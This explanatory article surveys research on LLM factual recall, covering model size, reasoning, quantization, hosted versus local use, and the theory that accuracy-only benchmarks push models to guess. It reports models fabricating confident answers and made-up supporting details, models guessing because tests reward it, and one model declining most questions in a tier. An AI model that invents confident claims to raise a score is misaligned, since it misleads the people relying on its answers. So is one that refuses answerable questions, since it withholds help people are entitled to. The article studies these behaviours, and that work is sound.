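Small models hardly recall references and fill in a template instead. Llama 3.2 1B produced 215 references, and SourceVerify could verify 22 of them. Eight of its nine references on political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different surnames for the first authors of 236 references, and a "Smith" appeared in its references on all 24 topics.

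In the middle of the range, quality rises steadily with the size of the model and the frequency of the fact, and models often cite a real paper but get some of its details wrong. SourceVerify fully verified 30% of the references from the 8-billion-parameter Llama, 63% from the 70-billion version and 72% from the 405-billion version. Near the top of the range, further gains are small. The largest closed models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored between 0.76 and 0.81, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.85.

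#### How far to trust the formula

The formula explains 60% of the variance in quality. Size alone explains 42%, and the number of works on the topic adds 18%. Much of the remaining variance seems to come from training. Models of the same or similar size differed by up to 0.23 in quality, and Llama models did consistently better than Gemma and Qwen models of similar size.

The study is also correlational. The researchers couldn't see the training text, so they used the number of scholarly works on a topic as a proxy for how often it appeared there. Larger models may also have had better training data. The experiments with invented facts provide stronger causal evidence because the experimenters controlled how often a model saw each fact. Those experiments show an effect in the same direction as the one Smith and colleagues found, but they can't confirm the coefficients.

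Smith co-founded SourceVerify and so has a financial interest in it. The other four authors compared its verdicts with human judgments. A simpler yes-or-no test of whether the title was exactly right gave almost the same fit, so the result doesn't depend on the details of the scoring.

### Facts that sources disagree about

Sources often disagree about little-known facts. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) used such disagreements to build ElephantBench, a test of 1,094 questions. They searched web pages that a standard quality filter would discard to find pairs that gave different answers to the same question. For example, one page says that Mother Teresa was born on 26 August 1910, and another says 27 August. A model achieves complete recall only if it gives both accounts and nothing false. The models had no access to search.

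Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged 5.5% complete recall. The best model, Kimi K3, has more than a trillion parameters and reached 52%.

These figures understate how often models recall something correct, because a model that gives only one account has still recalled a documented answer. Kimi K3 gave at least one error-free account on 98% of the questions, compared with an average of about 38% for the small models. The 52% figure therefore doesn't mean that Kimi K3 lacks half of these facts. Larger models have better recall by either measure.

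Model size doesn't fully determine recall here either. Qwen3.5 9B had slightly higher complete recall (12.3%) than Gemma 4 31B (11.9%), and Qwen3.6 27B scored about half as high as its predecessor of the same size.

Pan and colleagues also counted the pages supporting each account. Models gave both accounts more often when more pages supported the less common one. More pages for the dominant account mainly made the models more likely to give only that account.

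### Stored but out of reach

A model that gives a wrong answer may still have stored the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to try to distinguish facts a model hadn't stored from those it had stored but couldn't recall. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the answer appears and let it continue, or asked the question directly after that text. To test recall, they asked without the passage, in two phrasings and in both directions. For example, they might ask where Oasis played their first gig and, in reverse, which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

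By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. Without reasoning, however, they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them. The difficulty with rare facts was mostly in retrieving them. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited. It could recall 63% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages and 85% of those from the most-visited.

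Small models lack many facts that larger ones store. Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of the tested facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. The share of facts that the model had stored but could not recall rose as model size increased.

The recall test is stricter than the storage test, which exaggerates the gap to some extent. A model passes the storage test if it succeeds with either of two prompts, but it has to answer all four questions to pass the recall test. Developers are also especially likely to use Wikipedia as training text, so 95% would be far too optimistic for the records of a local archive.

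Even so, the result suggests that a model can store a fact too weakly to recall it from a bare question, but strongly enough to recall it when a whole paragraph points to it. Without adding parameters, it may therefore be possible to recover some of the facts that a large model seems to lack.

### Can longer reasoning replace size?

Many models can generate reasoning before they answer. This takes time and computation but no additional parameters, so if it improved recall, it could substitute for a larger model.

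Li compared 30 pairs of models with reasoning off and on. Accuracy went up in 18 pairs, and the average change was 2.3 points. Accuracy rises 16 points per tenfold increase in size, so this change is equivalent to about 40% more parameters. The results ranged from a gain of 17 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro to a loss of 11 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Li suspects many of the losses came from more frequent refusals. The gains were largest in the middle tiers and disappeared in the seventh.

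Reasoning can help even when a question has no steps to work through. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length as the original. Accuracy on a corrected version of SimpleQA still rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. The extra tokens apparently let the model do more computation, but the benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

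Real reasoning helped more than the filler. It tends to bring up related facts, which make the right answer easier to retrieve. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers extracted these facts and gave them to the model with reasoning switched off. But the model sometimes invents facts as it reasons, and its answers were more likely to be wrong when it did.

This fits the finding that large models store more than they can readily recall. In the study by Calderon and colleagues, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts a model had stored but couldn't recall directly. For facts it hadn't stored, the figure was at most 20%.

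Once reasoning is turned on, making it longer may add little accuracy. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, varied the length of reasoning in 14 models without search, and most gained little or no accuracy from longer reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting, but its accuracy hardly changed.

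Longer reasoning often mainly affected whether a model answered at all. On SimpleQA, the share of all questions that GPT-5 mini answered wrongly rose by more than 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. For OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, the increase was 25 points, and 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions on which it had previously abstained. In one case, its reasoning went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", with made-up supporting details, and the answer was still wrong. Grok-3 mini gave fewer wrong answers, but nearly always because it abstained rather than because it found the right answer.

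Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for the limit. Let *A* be the correct answer, *M* the trained model and *R* the final response. The response depends on the answer only through the model, so

*I*(*A*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *M*)

where *I* is the number of bits that one thing carries about another. However long the reasoning is, it can't add information about the answer that the model doesn't contain. If there are *m* equally likely answers, a standard result called Fano's inequality then says that the chance of failing to give the right one is at least

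1 − (*I*(*A*; *M*) + 1) / log₂ *m*

If the model has stored nothing about a birthday, *I* = 0 and *m* = 365, so it must fail at least 88% of the time. This bound is loose, since a blind guess fails 99.7% of the time. The theorem doesn't cover birthdays that the model has stored but can't retrieve directly, and reasoning can help with those.

Search removes the limit because it brings in new information. Zhao and colleagues found that longer reasoning raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy on a set of research questions from 41% to 53% when it could search. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left its accuracy unchanged and raised its rate of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

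Training could help models use reasoning to recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that telling gpt-oss-20b to think step by step raised recall by about 1 point, so the model doesn't reason as well as it could by default. It also showed that reinforcement learning can teach models to recall more of the facts they have stored.

The smallest models gain the least from reasoning. On ElephantBench, reasoning slightly lowered complete recall for the Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 4 billion parameters, and raised it by 0.7 to 4.4 points for those with 9 billion or more. A small model that lacks a fact needs a document that contains it, because more reasoning time won't supply it.

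### Refusals and undisclosed sizes

Li's accuracy score counts an abstention as a wrong answer, so a cautious model appears to know less than it does. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. But the newer model declined 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, compared with 15% for the older one. Greater reluctance to answer is a much simpler explanation for the lower score than Anthropic making the model more than 20 times smaller, as accuracy alone would suggest. However, the refusals don't show how many of the declined questions the model would have answered correctly.

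This is a good reason not to compare two models' knowledge by accuracy alone, but it is a weaker objection to the claim that larger models generally recall more. In the study by Smith and colleagues, only one of the 912 requests for a list of references was refused, yet recall still rose steeply with the number of parameters.

Li also ran the calculation backwards to estimate the size of closed models from their accuracy, but these estimates are much less reliable. In the first version of the paper, Li estimated that GPT-5.5 had about 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC found that the code raised negative scores to zero within each tier, contrary to the paper's description, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, which they don't consider reliable either.

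Li replied that AI agents had generated the paper, code and data in about four days, with no review before publication, and agreed that the method could not reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version removes the penalty for wrong answers and drops 89 faulty questions. It estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The method can be far off even for models whose size is known. It put Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, at about 18 billion, and a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model at about 490 billion.

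The errors in these estimates do little to weaken the relation they are based on, which comes from models whose sizes are public. But the estimates are too unreliable to cite as facts about GPT-5.5 or Claude.

### Why the best scores could double

The best accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose from 39% to 79% within about a year, though the questions were partly different. This may seem to conflict with Li's finding that recall at a fixed model size hasn't measurably improved.

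The two results are compatible because Li compared open-weight models of equal size, whereas a leaderboard shows the best model at each date, whatever its size. The leading companies don't publish parameter counts, so their newer models may simply be larger.

Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. At Li's average rate of 16 points per tenfold increase in parameters, a gain of 40 points would take more than 300 times as many parameters. Even in the tier where accuracy rises fastest with size, it would take about 22 times as many. Accuracy may rise faster with size on AA-Omniscience than on Li's questions, but probably not by enough for size alone to account for the 40 points.

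Better retrieval of stored facts or a greater readiness to answer could account for some of the rest. Developers may also have trained their models more heavily on the kinds of sources that AA-Omniscience draws on, such as official documentation and legal texts. That would improve recall of those facts but do little for recall of the founding years of museums and bridges. The scores on Li's own test are consistent with this. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was available before AA-Omniscience existed, scored 79.5% there, and the much newer Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5%.

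There would be evidence of a real conflict if a leading model had doubled its accuracy on the same obscure questions without gaining parameters or abstaining less often. Checking this would require companies to disclose their models' sizes.

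## What differs when a model runs locally

Comparing ChatGPT with a model on a laptop usually combines four differences. The hosted model is probably much larger, and the laptop model probably stores each parameter with fewer bits. The hosted product may search the web before it answers. Its provider can change the model at any time, while the file on the laptop stays the same until the user replaces it.

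A model makes much the same mistakes on a laptop as in a data centre if the weights, precision, settings and context are the same, because both compute nearly the same probabilities.

### What fits in memory

To run at a reasonable speed, a model needs all its parameters in memory. The space they take is:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

At 4 bits per parameter, the weights of a model with 8 billion parameters take up about 4 GB, those of a 70-billion-parameter model about 35 GB, and those of a trillion-parameter model about 500 GB. Developers often publish weights at 16 bits per parameter, which takes four times as much space.

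Real file sizes match this. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from a university in Abu Dhabi, lists 758 GB of 16-bit weights for a model with 379 billion parameters. But a model's name can understate its size. The family's "7B" model has 9.0 billion parameters, because the name doesn't count the tables that convert tokens to and from the model's internal numbers, so its file is 18 GB rather than 14 GB.

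The model also needs memory for its context. K2-Horizon 7B stores 2,048 numbers per token in each of its 36 layers, or about 147,000 bytes per token in total at 16 bits per number. A context of 8,000 tokens adds 1.2 GB, and one of 128,000 tokens adds about 19 GB, four times the size of the model's parameters at 4 bits.

A laptop with 16 GB of memory can hold roughly 10 billion parameters at 4 bits and still run other programs. A mixture-of-experts model must also fit all its parameters in memory. K2-Horizon's 36B-A4B, for example, uses under 5 billion parameters for each token but needs memory for all 37 billion.

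Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family shows what models gain from the extra memory. The last column gives each model's score on ElephantBench, the test of facts on which web pages disagree. The score is the share of questions for which Pan and colleagues found at least one documented answer and no false one in the model's response.

| Qwen3.5 model | Memory at 4 bits | Machine | Error-free recall |
|---|---|---|---|
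| 2B | 1 GB | Phone | 19% |
| 4B | 2 GB | Laptop | 49% |
| 9B | 4.5 GB | Laptop | 59% |
| 27B | 13.5 GB | Laptop with 32 GB | 75% |
| 122B | 61 GB | Workstation | 85% |
| 397B | 199 GB | Server | 92% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 96%, but by calculation its 1.6 trillion parameters need about 800 GB of memory when compressed to 4 bits each. Compressing a model this way might lower its score a little.

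### How quantization works

Quantization replaces each parameter with a nearby value from a short list. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, describes the formats in llama.cpp, a program that many people use to run models locally. The simplest 4-bit format works like this:

1. The program divides the parameters into blocks of 32.
2. It picks a scale for each block, so that every parameter divided by the scale falls roughly between −8 and 7.
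3. It rounds each result to a whole number. There are 16 possibilities, which take 4 bits.
4. It stores the whole numbers and the scale. When the model runs, multiplying the two gives an approximation of the original parameter.

With a scale of 0.05, a parameter of 0.137 is divided by the scale to give 2.74, which rounds to 3 and is restored as 0.15. A parameter of 0.02 becomes zero. If the same block contained a parameter of −4.0, the scale would have to be 0.5, and 0.137 would also become zero. Small blocks limit this error to a few parameters, but every block needs its own scale, so Kurt's 4-bit files of Llama 3.1 8B use 4.6 to 5.1 bits per parameter.

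Each bit removed from a model's weights roughly doubles the gap between the values they can take, so going from 8 bits to 4 makes the gap about 17 times as wide. Methods such as GPTQ reduce the resulting error by running sample text through the model and choosing values that keep its outputs close to the original model's.

### What compression does to recall

Reducing a model's weights to 8 bits causes a hardly measurable loss of factual recall. *Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 9,696 questions about facts such as a company's chief executive or a person's mother.

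| Model | Original | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.3% | 63.0–63.2% | 60.1–60.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73.1% | 73.0–73.1% | 70.3–70.6%, and one at 25.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.6% | 77.0% | 71.8–72.2% |

(The table leaves out a Llama result of 71.4% labelled as 8-bit GPTQ. The paper's list of models has only a 4-bit GPTQ version of Llama, so the label is probably a slip.)

The losses at 4 bits were uneven. One 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 7B still got every capital city right, but its accuracy on chief executives fell from 49% to 39%.

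Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, rounded the activations of four models, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it runs, to 4 bits and examined which facts the models lost. At the best settings, accuracy on questions answered from memory fell by 10–23% in relative terms. Each model lost 43–51% of the answers that only it had known. Three of the models lost only 6–9% of the answers that all four had known, and the smallest model lost 19%. Local programs mostly round only the parameters, so the size of these losses doesn't carry over to them directly.

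Random noise of the same size removed the same kinds of fact. This suggests that rare facts are the easiest to disturb, in which case rounding the parameters should also remove them first.

Reasoning accuracy seems to drop only slightly when models are quantized to 4 bits. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) analysed more than 30,000 outputs from five kinds of model on four reasoning tests, and the largest drop in accuracy was 3.1 points. The types of failure changed more. In Llama 3.2 3B, skipped steps accounted for 78% of the failures behind wrong answers, up from 44%.

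Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models*. They tested 293 combinations of model and compression settings and found that reasoning is more sensitive to precision than recall is. They measured loss as the negative logarithm of accuracy, after correcting for chance. By their formula, going from 8 bits to 4 multiplies this loss by 1.73 for reasoning and 1.48 for recall in Qwen3 models. In Llama 3 models the factors are nearly equal, at 1.95 and 1.91.

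Kurt's results suggest that the disagreement is partly due to how far the models are compressed. At 4 bits, Llama 3.1 8B lost at most 2.0 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and 1.4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. With the smallest 3-bit format, it lost 9.3 and 4.2. MMLU is also multiple-choice, so a model may recognise an answer that it could not recall unaided.

The quality of the particular compressed copy also matters. The Qwen2.5 14B copy that fell to 25.2% used 4-bit GPTQ, while a 4-bit copy made with another method scored 70.6%. *You Had One Job* (2025) reports that Gemma 2 9B fell from 62% to about 52% on the trivia test TriviaQA with two common methods, but only to 61% with a third, whose file was about 45% larger.

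In the same study, Qwen2 7B's score rose from 0.7% to 14.8% after compression, which can't reflect new knowledge. The score counts exact matches, so compression must have changed how the model worded its answers. Some apparent losses of knowledge may also be changes in wording.

Studies disagree much less about 2-bit models. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) found that 2-bit models failed universally on a test of factual recall. By choosing the settings carefully, Zhou and colleagues could preserve some recall, but not reasoning, in 2-bit models with at least 4 billion parameters. Morris and colleagues estimate that a model stores about 3.6 bits per parameter, which may explain these results because a 2-bit parameter cannot hold that much.

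With a fixed amount of memory, a larger model at 4 bits usually does better than a smaller one at 8 bits. Qwen2.5 14B at 4 bits and Qwen2.5 7B at 8 bits both take about 7 GB. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the larger model answered about 70% of the questions correctly and the smaller one 63%. The copy that scored 25.2% is a good reason to test any downloaded file on a few known facts before relying on it.

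### What a hosted service adds and hides

The provider of a hosted product may run a search, pass some requests to a different model, or add a system prompt (instructions that come before the user's text). A correct answer about a rare fact may therefore come from a web page and reveal little about what the model can recall.

Even requests sent through the programming interface can have hidden text added to them. For *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) sent the question "What is today's date?" to many models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to other providers. The bill showed 12 input tokens for GPT-4o and 1,247 for xAI's Grok 4.7. Either xAI or OpenRouter had added more than 1,200 tokens, and Parikh couldn't see what they contained. Five other models gave the correct date, which they couldn't have learned in training, although their bills showed no added text.

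Companies that host the same open-weight model may not offer the same service. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists quantization, context windows and safety filters among the differences. Parikh checked 96 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer a model, by asking each for one-word answers to questions such as "Name a smell". The pattern of answers identifies a model quite reliably, and 92 endpoints matched the model they claimed to offer. Of the other four, one claimed to offer Meta's Llama 4 Maverick but was running Google's Gemma 4, a much smaller model. Its replies named Gemma 4, and the token counts on its bills matched Gemma's. Another fitted the claimed model with reasoning switched off, and Parikh could not resolve the remaining two.

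An endpoint can also run the right model differently. In Parikh's audit, 22 endpoints gave answers that differed measurably from other providers' answers for the same model, and 18 of these still matched the claimed model best. Reasoning settings were one cause. DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned before nearly every answer at 11 of its 15 endpoints and never did so at three. Reasoning can help a model recall a fact, so two people who use the same model through different endpoints may get different answers to the same question.

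*Model Equality Testing* (2024) compared 31 Llama endpoints with the weights Meta had published and, according to Parikh, found that 11 had a different distribution of outputs. That share is much higher than Parikh's 4 mismatches in 96, but the earlier test checked for any difference in output, while Parikh's main test only identified which model an endpoint most resembled. At the time, only two of the nine providers disclosed changes that would affect outputs.

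*Token Arena* (2026) proposes publishing a fidelity score for every endpoint, based on how closely its token probabilities match those of the developer's own service. Endpoints scoring below 95 out of 100 would be labeled "quantized or modified".

Unannounced changes to hosted models are harder to detect. Parikh found that 14 hosted models gave the same most common answer as they had weeks or months earlier on 89% of questions. When a single day's answers were split in half, the two halves agreed on only 84% of questions, though each half had fewer samples. There is therefore little sign that these models had changed much, but the measure is coarse and could easily miss a small update that affected only rare facts.

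### What local use offers

A downloaded model doesn't change, so a researcher who saves the weights, software and settings can rerun a test years later, whereas a provider can withdraw a hosted model. Repeating a test exactly is also difficult on shared servers. Parikh cites an experiment in which Qwen3 235B produced 80 different texts in 1,000 attempts at the same prompt, even though it always chose the most probable token. The number of requests a server processes together affects rounding in its calculations, and a tiny difference can change which token is most probable.

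Running a model locally also keeps questions private, which matters when they involve patient records or an archive's unpublished letters. They are no longer private if the user adds a web search tool that sends them to a search company.

Local software can also show the probability of every token. In the earlier example, the user would see 0.97 beside Harvard's founding year and 0.02 beside the historical society's, and know to check the second. Some hosted interfaces return token probabilities too, but many chat apps don't show them. A high probability doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct, since a model can be consistently wrong.

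Published weights also give users access to the model's internal states. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) used these states in three 4-bit chat models to distinguish truthful answers from hallucinated ones. This can help a user decide which answers to doubt, though it doesn't add facts to the model.

### Do local models hallucinate more?

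In the usual comparison, locally run models fabricate more than hosted ones. *Faster Reasoning at the Edge* gives Qwen3 8B, which fits easily on a laptop, a net score of −66 on AA-Omniscience, which means at least 66 wrong answers per 100 questions. Google's hosted Gemini 4 Argon gave about 8 wrong answers per 100 on the original questions and at most about 4 on the current ones. But this compares a small model that guesses with a very large one that often abstains.

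Training can change the first model's behaviour without making it any larger. Liquid AI, a company that specialises in small models, reports AA-Omniscience results for two versions of its 8-billion-parameter model:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-8B-A1B | 7.3% | 92.5% | 86 |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 8.7% | 36.5% | 33 |

The newer model recalls only slightly more facts than the older one, but it gives less than half as many wrong answers. Its net score of −25 is close to the −23 of DeepSeek V3.2, which has more than 600 billion parameters.

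LFM3-1.7B is small enough for a phone. It fits in about 1 GB at 4 bits, according to Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026). Its hallucination rate on the current AA-Omniscience questions is 8%, so it gives at most about 8 wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude Fable 5.2, the hosted model that leads the ranking, gives 12 wrong answers per 100 but also answers 79 correctly. LFM3-1.7B would answer far fewer correctly if it recalls about as much as other models of its size.

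Publishing a model's weights does not make it less reliable. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, failed to give a single error-free account on 2.4% of ElephantBench questions, compared with 2.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 5.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, both proprietary. Kimi K3 has more than a trillion parameters, so most people who want their own copy would have to rent servers. They would still control the version, the precision and the system prompt, although the model wouldn't be local in the ordinary sense.

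A collection of documents helps a small model most, because reading depends much less on size than recall does. In the study by Sathyanarayanan and Xu, the uncompressed Qwen3 1.7B and 4B models answered 36% and 47% of TriviaQA questions correctly from memory. On CoQA, where a short passage contains the answer, they scored 80 and 84 out of 100 for overlap with the reference answers. The two tests use different questions and scoring, so only the gaps between the models are comparable, and the gap was much smaller on CoQA. Compression also harmed reading less than recall. Rounding the activations to 4 bits at the best settings lowered CoQA scores by at most 6%.

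Liquid AI recommends the 1.2-billion-parameter version of LFM2.5, one of its smallest models, for extracting data and answering from retrieved documents, but not for "knowledge-intensive tasks".

Long documents are still a problem. The same two Qwen models scored only 30 and 34 out of 100 on six sets of questions about texts of up to 8,000 tokens. It is better to give a small model the relevant paragraph than the whole report, but the search software then has to find that paragraph. If it doesn't, the model has to abstain or guess.

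## Why training leads models to guess

A model that lacks a fact could avoid a false answer by abstaining, but most models guess. Kalai and colleagues trace this to both stages of training. After pretraining, a model makes errors about facts that follow no pattern, even if every sentence in its training text is true. Post-training could then teach the model to abstain, but developers judge their models mostly by tests on which guessing raises the score. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revises the argument for *Nature* and adds an experiment with four leading models.

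### Generating valid answers and recognising them

Kalai and colleagues compare generating a valid answer with classifying a given answer as valid or not, which seems easier. They prove that a calibrated model that classifies badly must also generate errors.

Suppose the plausible answers to a question consist of a set *V* of valid answers and a set *E* of errors. Half the examples in the classification test come from the same source as the training text, which the theory assumes is free of errors. The other half are random picks from *E*. Any language model can take this test without further training. It classifies an answer as valid if it gives that answer a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. The theorem is then:

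generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

- Generation error is the probability that the model's own answer is false.
- Classification error is the share of test examples the model puts in the wrong class. Tossing a coin would give 1/2, so the factor of 2 lets the bound get close to 100%.
- |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid answers divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many ways to be wrong and few to be right.
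- δ measures miscalibration. Take all the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/|*E*|. δ is the gap between their total probability in the model and their total share in the source text.

For a person whose birthday the model has never seen, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". If the model gives each date a probability of 1/365, every date falls just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies them all as errors, including the right one. If the source text always gives the date, the right date makes up half the test, so the classification error is 1/2. No answer is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

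The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. A false answer with a probability above 1/|*E*| makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, so the model generates it at least twice as often as it appears there. When a calibrated model gives valid answers too little probability, the missing probability can't go to the answers above the threshold, so it goes to those below. Nearly all of these are errors if errors far outnumber valid answers.

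Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns. A model can learn to classify spellings almost perfectly, and the bound then drops to about zero. Errors also occur when a pattern exists but the model is badly suited to learning it. DeepSeek-V3 processes tokens rather than letters, and in ten attempts it counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

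### Facts that appear once

Birthdays have no pattern, so a model cannot infer the ones it has never seen. Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate to estimate how many birthdays are unseen. A singleton is a question that appears with an answer exactly once in the training data, and the singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples.

Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of birthdays. Many are about celebrities, but 20 million are about people who appear only once, perhaps in an obituary, so the singleton rate is 20%. About one in five further statements should then be about someone new, according to a method of estimating what a sample has missed that goes back to Alan Turing. If users ask about people in the same proportions, about 20% of their questions will be about birthdays missing from the training data, and a calibrated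 model will get almost all of those wrong.

The exact theorem has correction terms. With *N* training examples, and with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

For the 100 million statements and a perfectly calibrated model, the bound is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5% = 18%. A companion result shows that some calibrated method would have an error rate of at most 20.1%, so the estimate of 20% is about right. With only 10,000 examples, the third term would be 90% and the bound would be useless.

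The errors are mostly about people the model has never seen. The theorem allows a model to memorise every singleton perfectly, which real models can't do because their storage is limited. Models often fabricate scholarly references, for example, even though the singleton rate for papers should be low, since most appear several times in bibliographies, CVs and web pages. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The singleton rate therefore explains errors about unknown birthdays much better than it explains fabricated references.

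In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the prediction on models simple enough to control completely. They took 20,000 facts about films, each consisting of an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They varied how often each fact appeared, drew 5,000 training examples and trained a bigram model, which picks each item based only on the one before it. The model generated 5,000 statements, and any statement not among the 20,000 facts counted as a hallucination. Hallucinations rose with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training examples. They found the same relationship when they gave facts to large language models in the prompt.

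### Giving up calibration

Because the theorem subtracts δ, a model can make fewer errors by being miscalibrated. Miao and Kearns deliberately miscalibrated models by giving some training examples extra weight, without changing the share of facts that appeared once. The hallucination rate fell, even when they reweighted only a small fraction of the examples. They suggest that developers, who usually remove duplicates from training text, might put some back.

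But extra weight also makes a model more likely to repeat its training examples. A model that only repeated true examples would make no errors, but it would produce nothing new. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

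Pretraining works against miscalibration. If a model gave its most probable answers too much total probability, scaling those probabilities down slightly would improve its predictions of the training text, so training would push them down. Post-training optimizes for other objectives. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning.

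Miscalibration in this sense isn't necessarily a fault. If a model answers "I don't know" to the birthday question when the source text always gives a date, δ is 1 and the bound becomes trivial. The model's answers no longer match its source text, but they contain no false claims.

### Inevitable or avoidable

Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models that fit their training text well. They describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database of questions and answers or with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". A model that always said "I don't know" would also never hallucinate.

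*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes the opposite view, that some baseline rate of hallucination is guaranteed and bad incentives raise it. Both views can be right, because they concern different systems. A model that must answer every question will sometimes be wrong, since nobody can work out an unlisted birthday or decrypt a well-encrypted message without the key. A system that is allowed to abstain can avoid those errors, if abstaining doesn't count as a failure.

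People want a system between the two that answers nearly every question it can and abstains on the rest. The database shows that a system can avoid hallucination, but not that a general chatbot can do so and still be useful. A chatbot has to judge how likely each answer is to be right, and it will sometimes misjudge.

A model doesn't always need to be large to abstain when it should. Kalai and colleagues point out that a small model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, whereas a model with some knowledge of it has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

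### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain whenever it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. If a model's best guess has probability *q* of being right, guessing scores *q* points on average and abstaining scores none, so guessing is better for any *q* above zero, even 1/365. Search doesn't change this, because guessing still has the higher average score whenever the search finds nothing.

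"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used tests, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, which scores replies to real users from 1 to 10. Even there, a reply that doesn't help the user should get a 3 or 4, while a fair reply containing hallucinations should get a 5 or 6.

A test can't change a model directly, but developers use scores to choose training data, methods and the version to release. A developer who makes a model more cautious may see its headline score fall. In the *Nature* study, Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini on SimpleQA, first with the plain questions and then with an instruction to make a best guess:

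| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On plain questions, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. The last row shows that by abstaining, GPT-5-mini withholds correct answers to about 6% of the questions and avoids wrong answers to about 56%.

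OpenAI released GPT-5-mini anyway, so accuracy rankings don't force developers to build models that guess. They only make caution look worse than it is.

### Stating the penalty for an error

Kalai and colleagues propose to put a confidence threshold *t* in the question itself. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If an answer has a probability *q* of being right, its average score is

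*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. For a model that is 70% sure, the rule works out as follows:

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score if it answers | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.2 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.0 | Abstain |

The 2025 version mistakenly gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2. AA-Omniscience's net score uses the penalty of 1.

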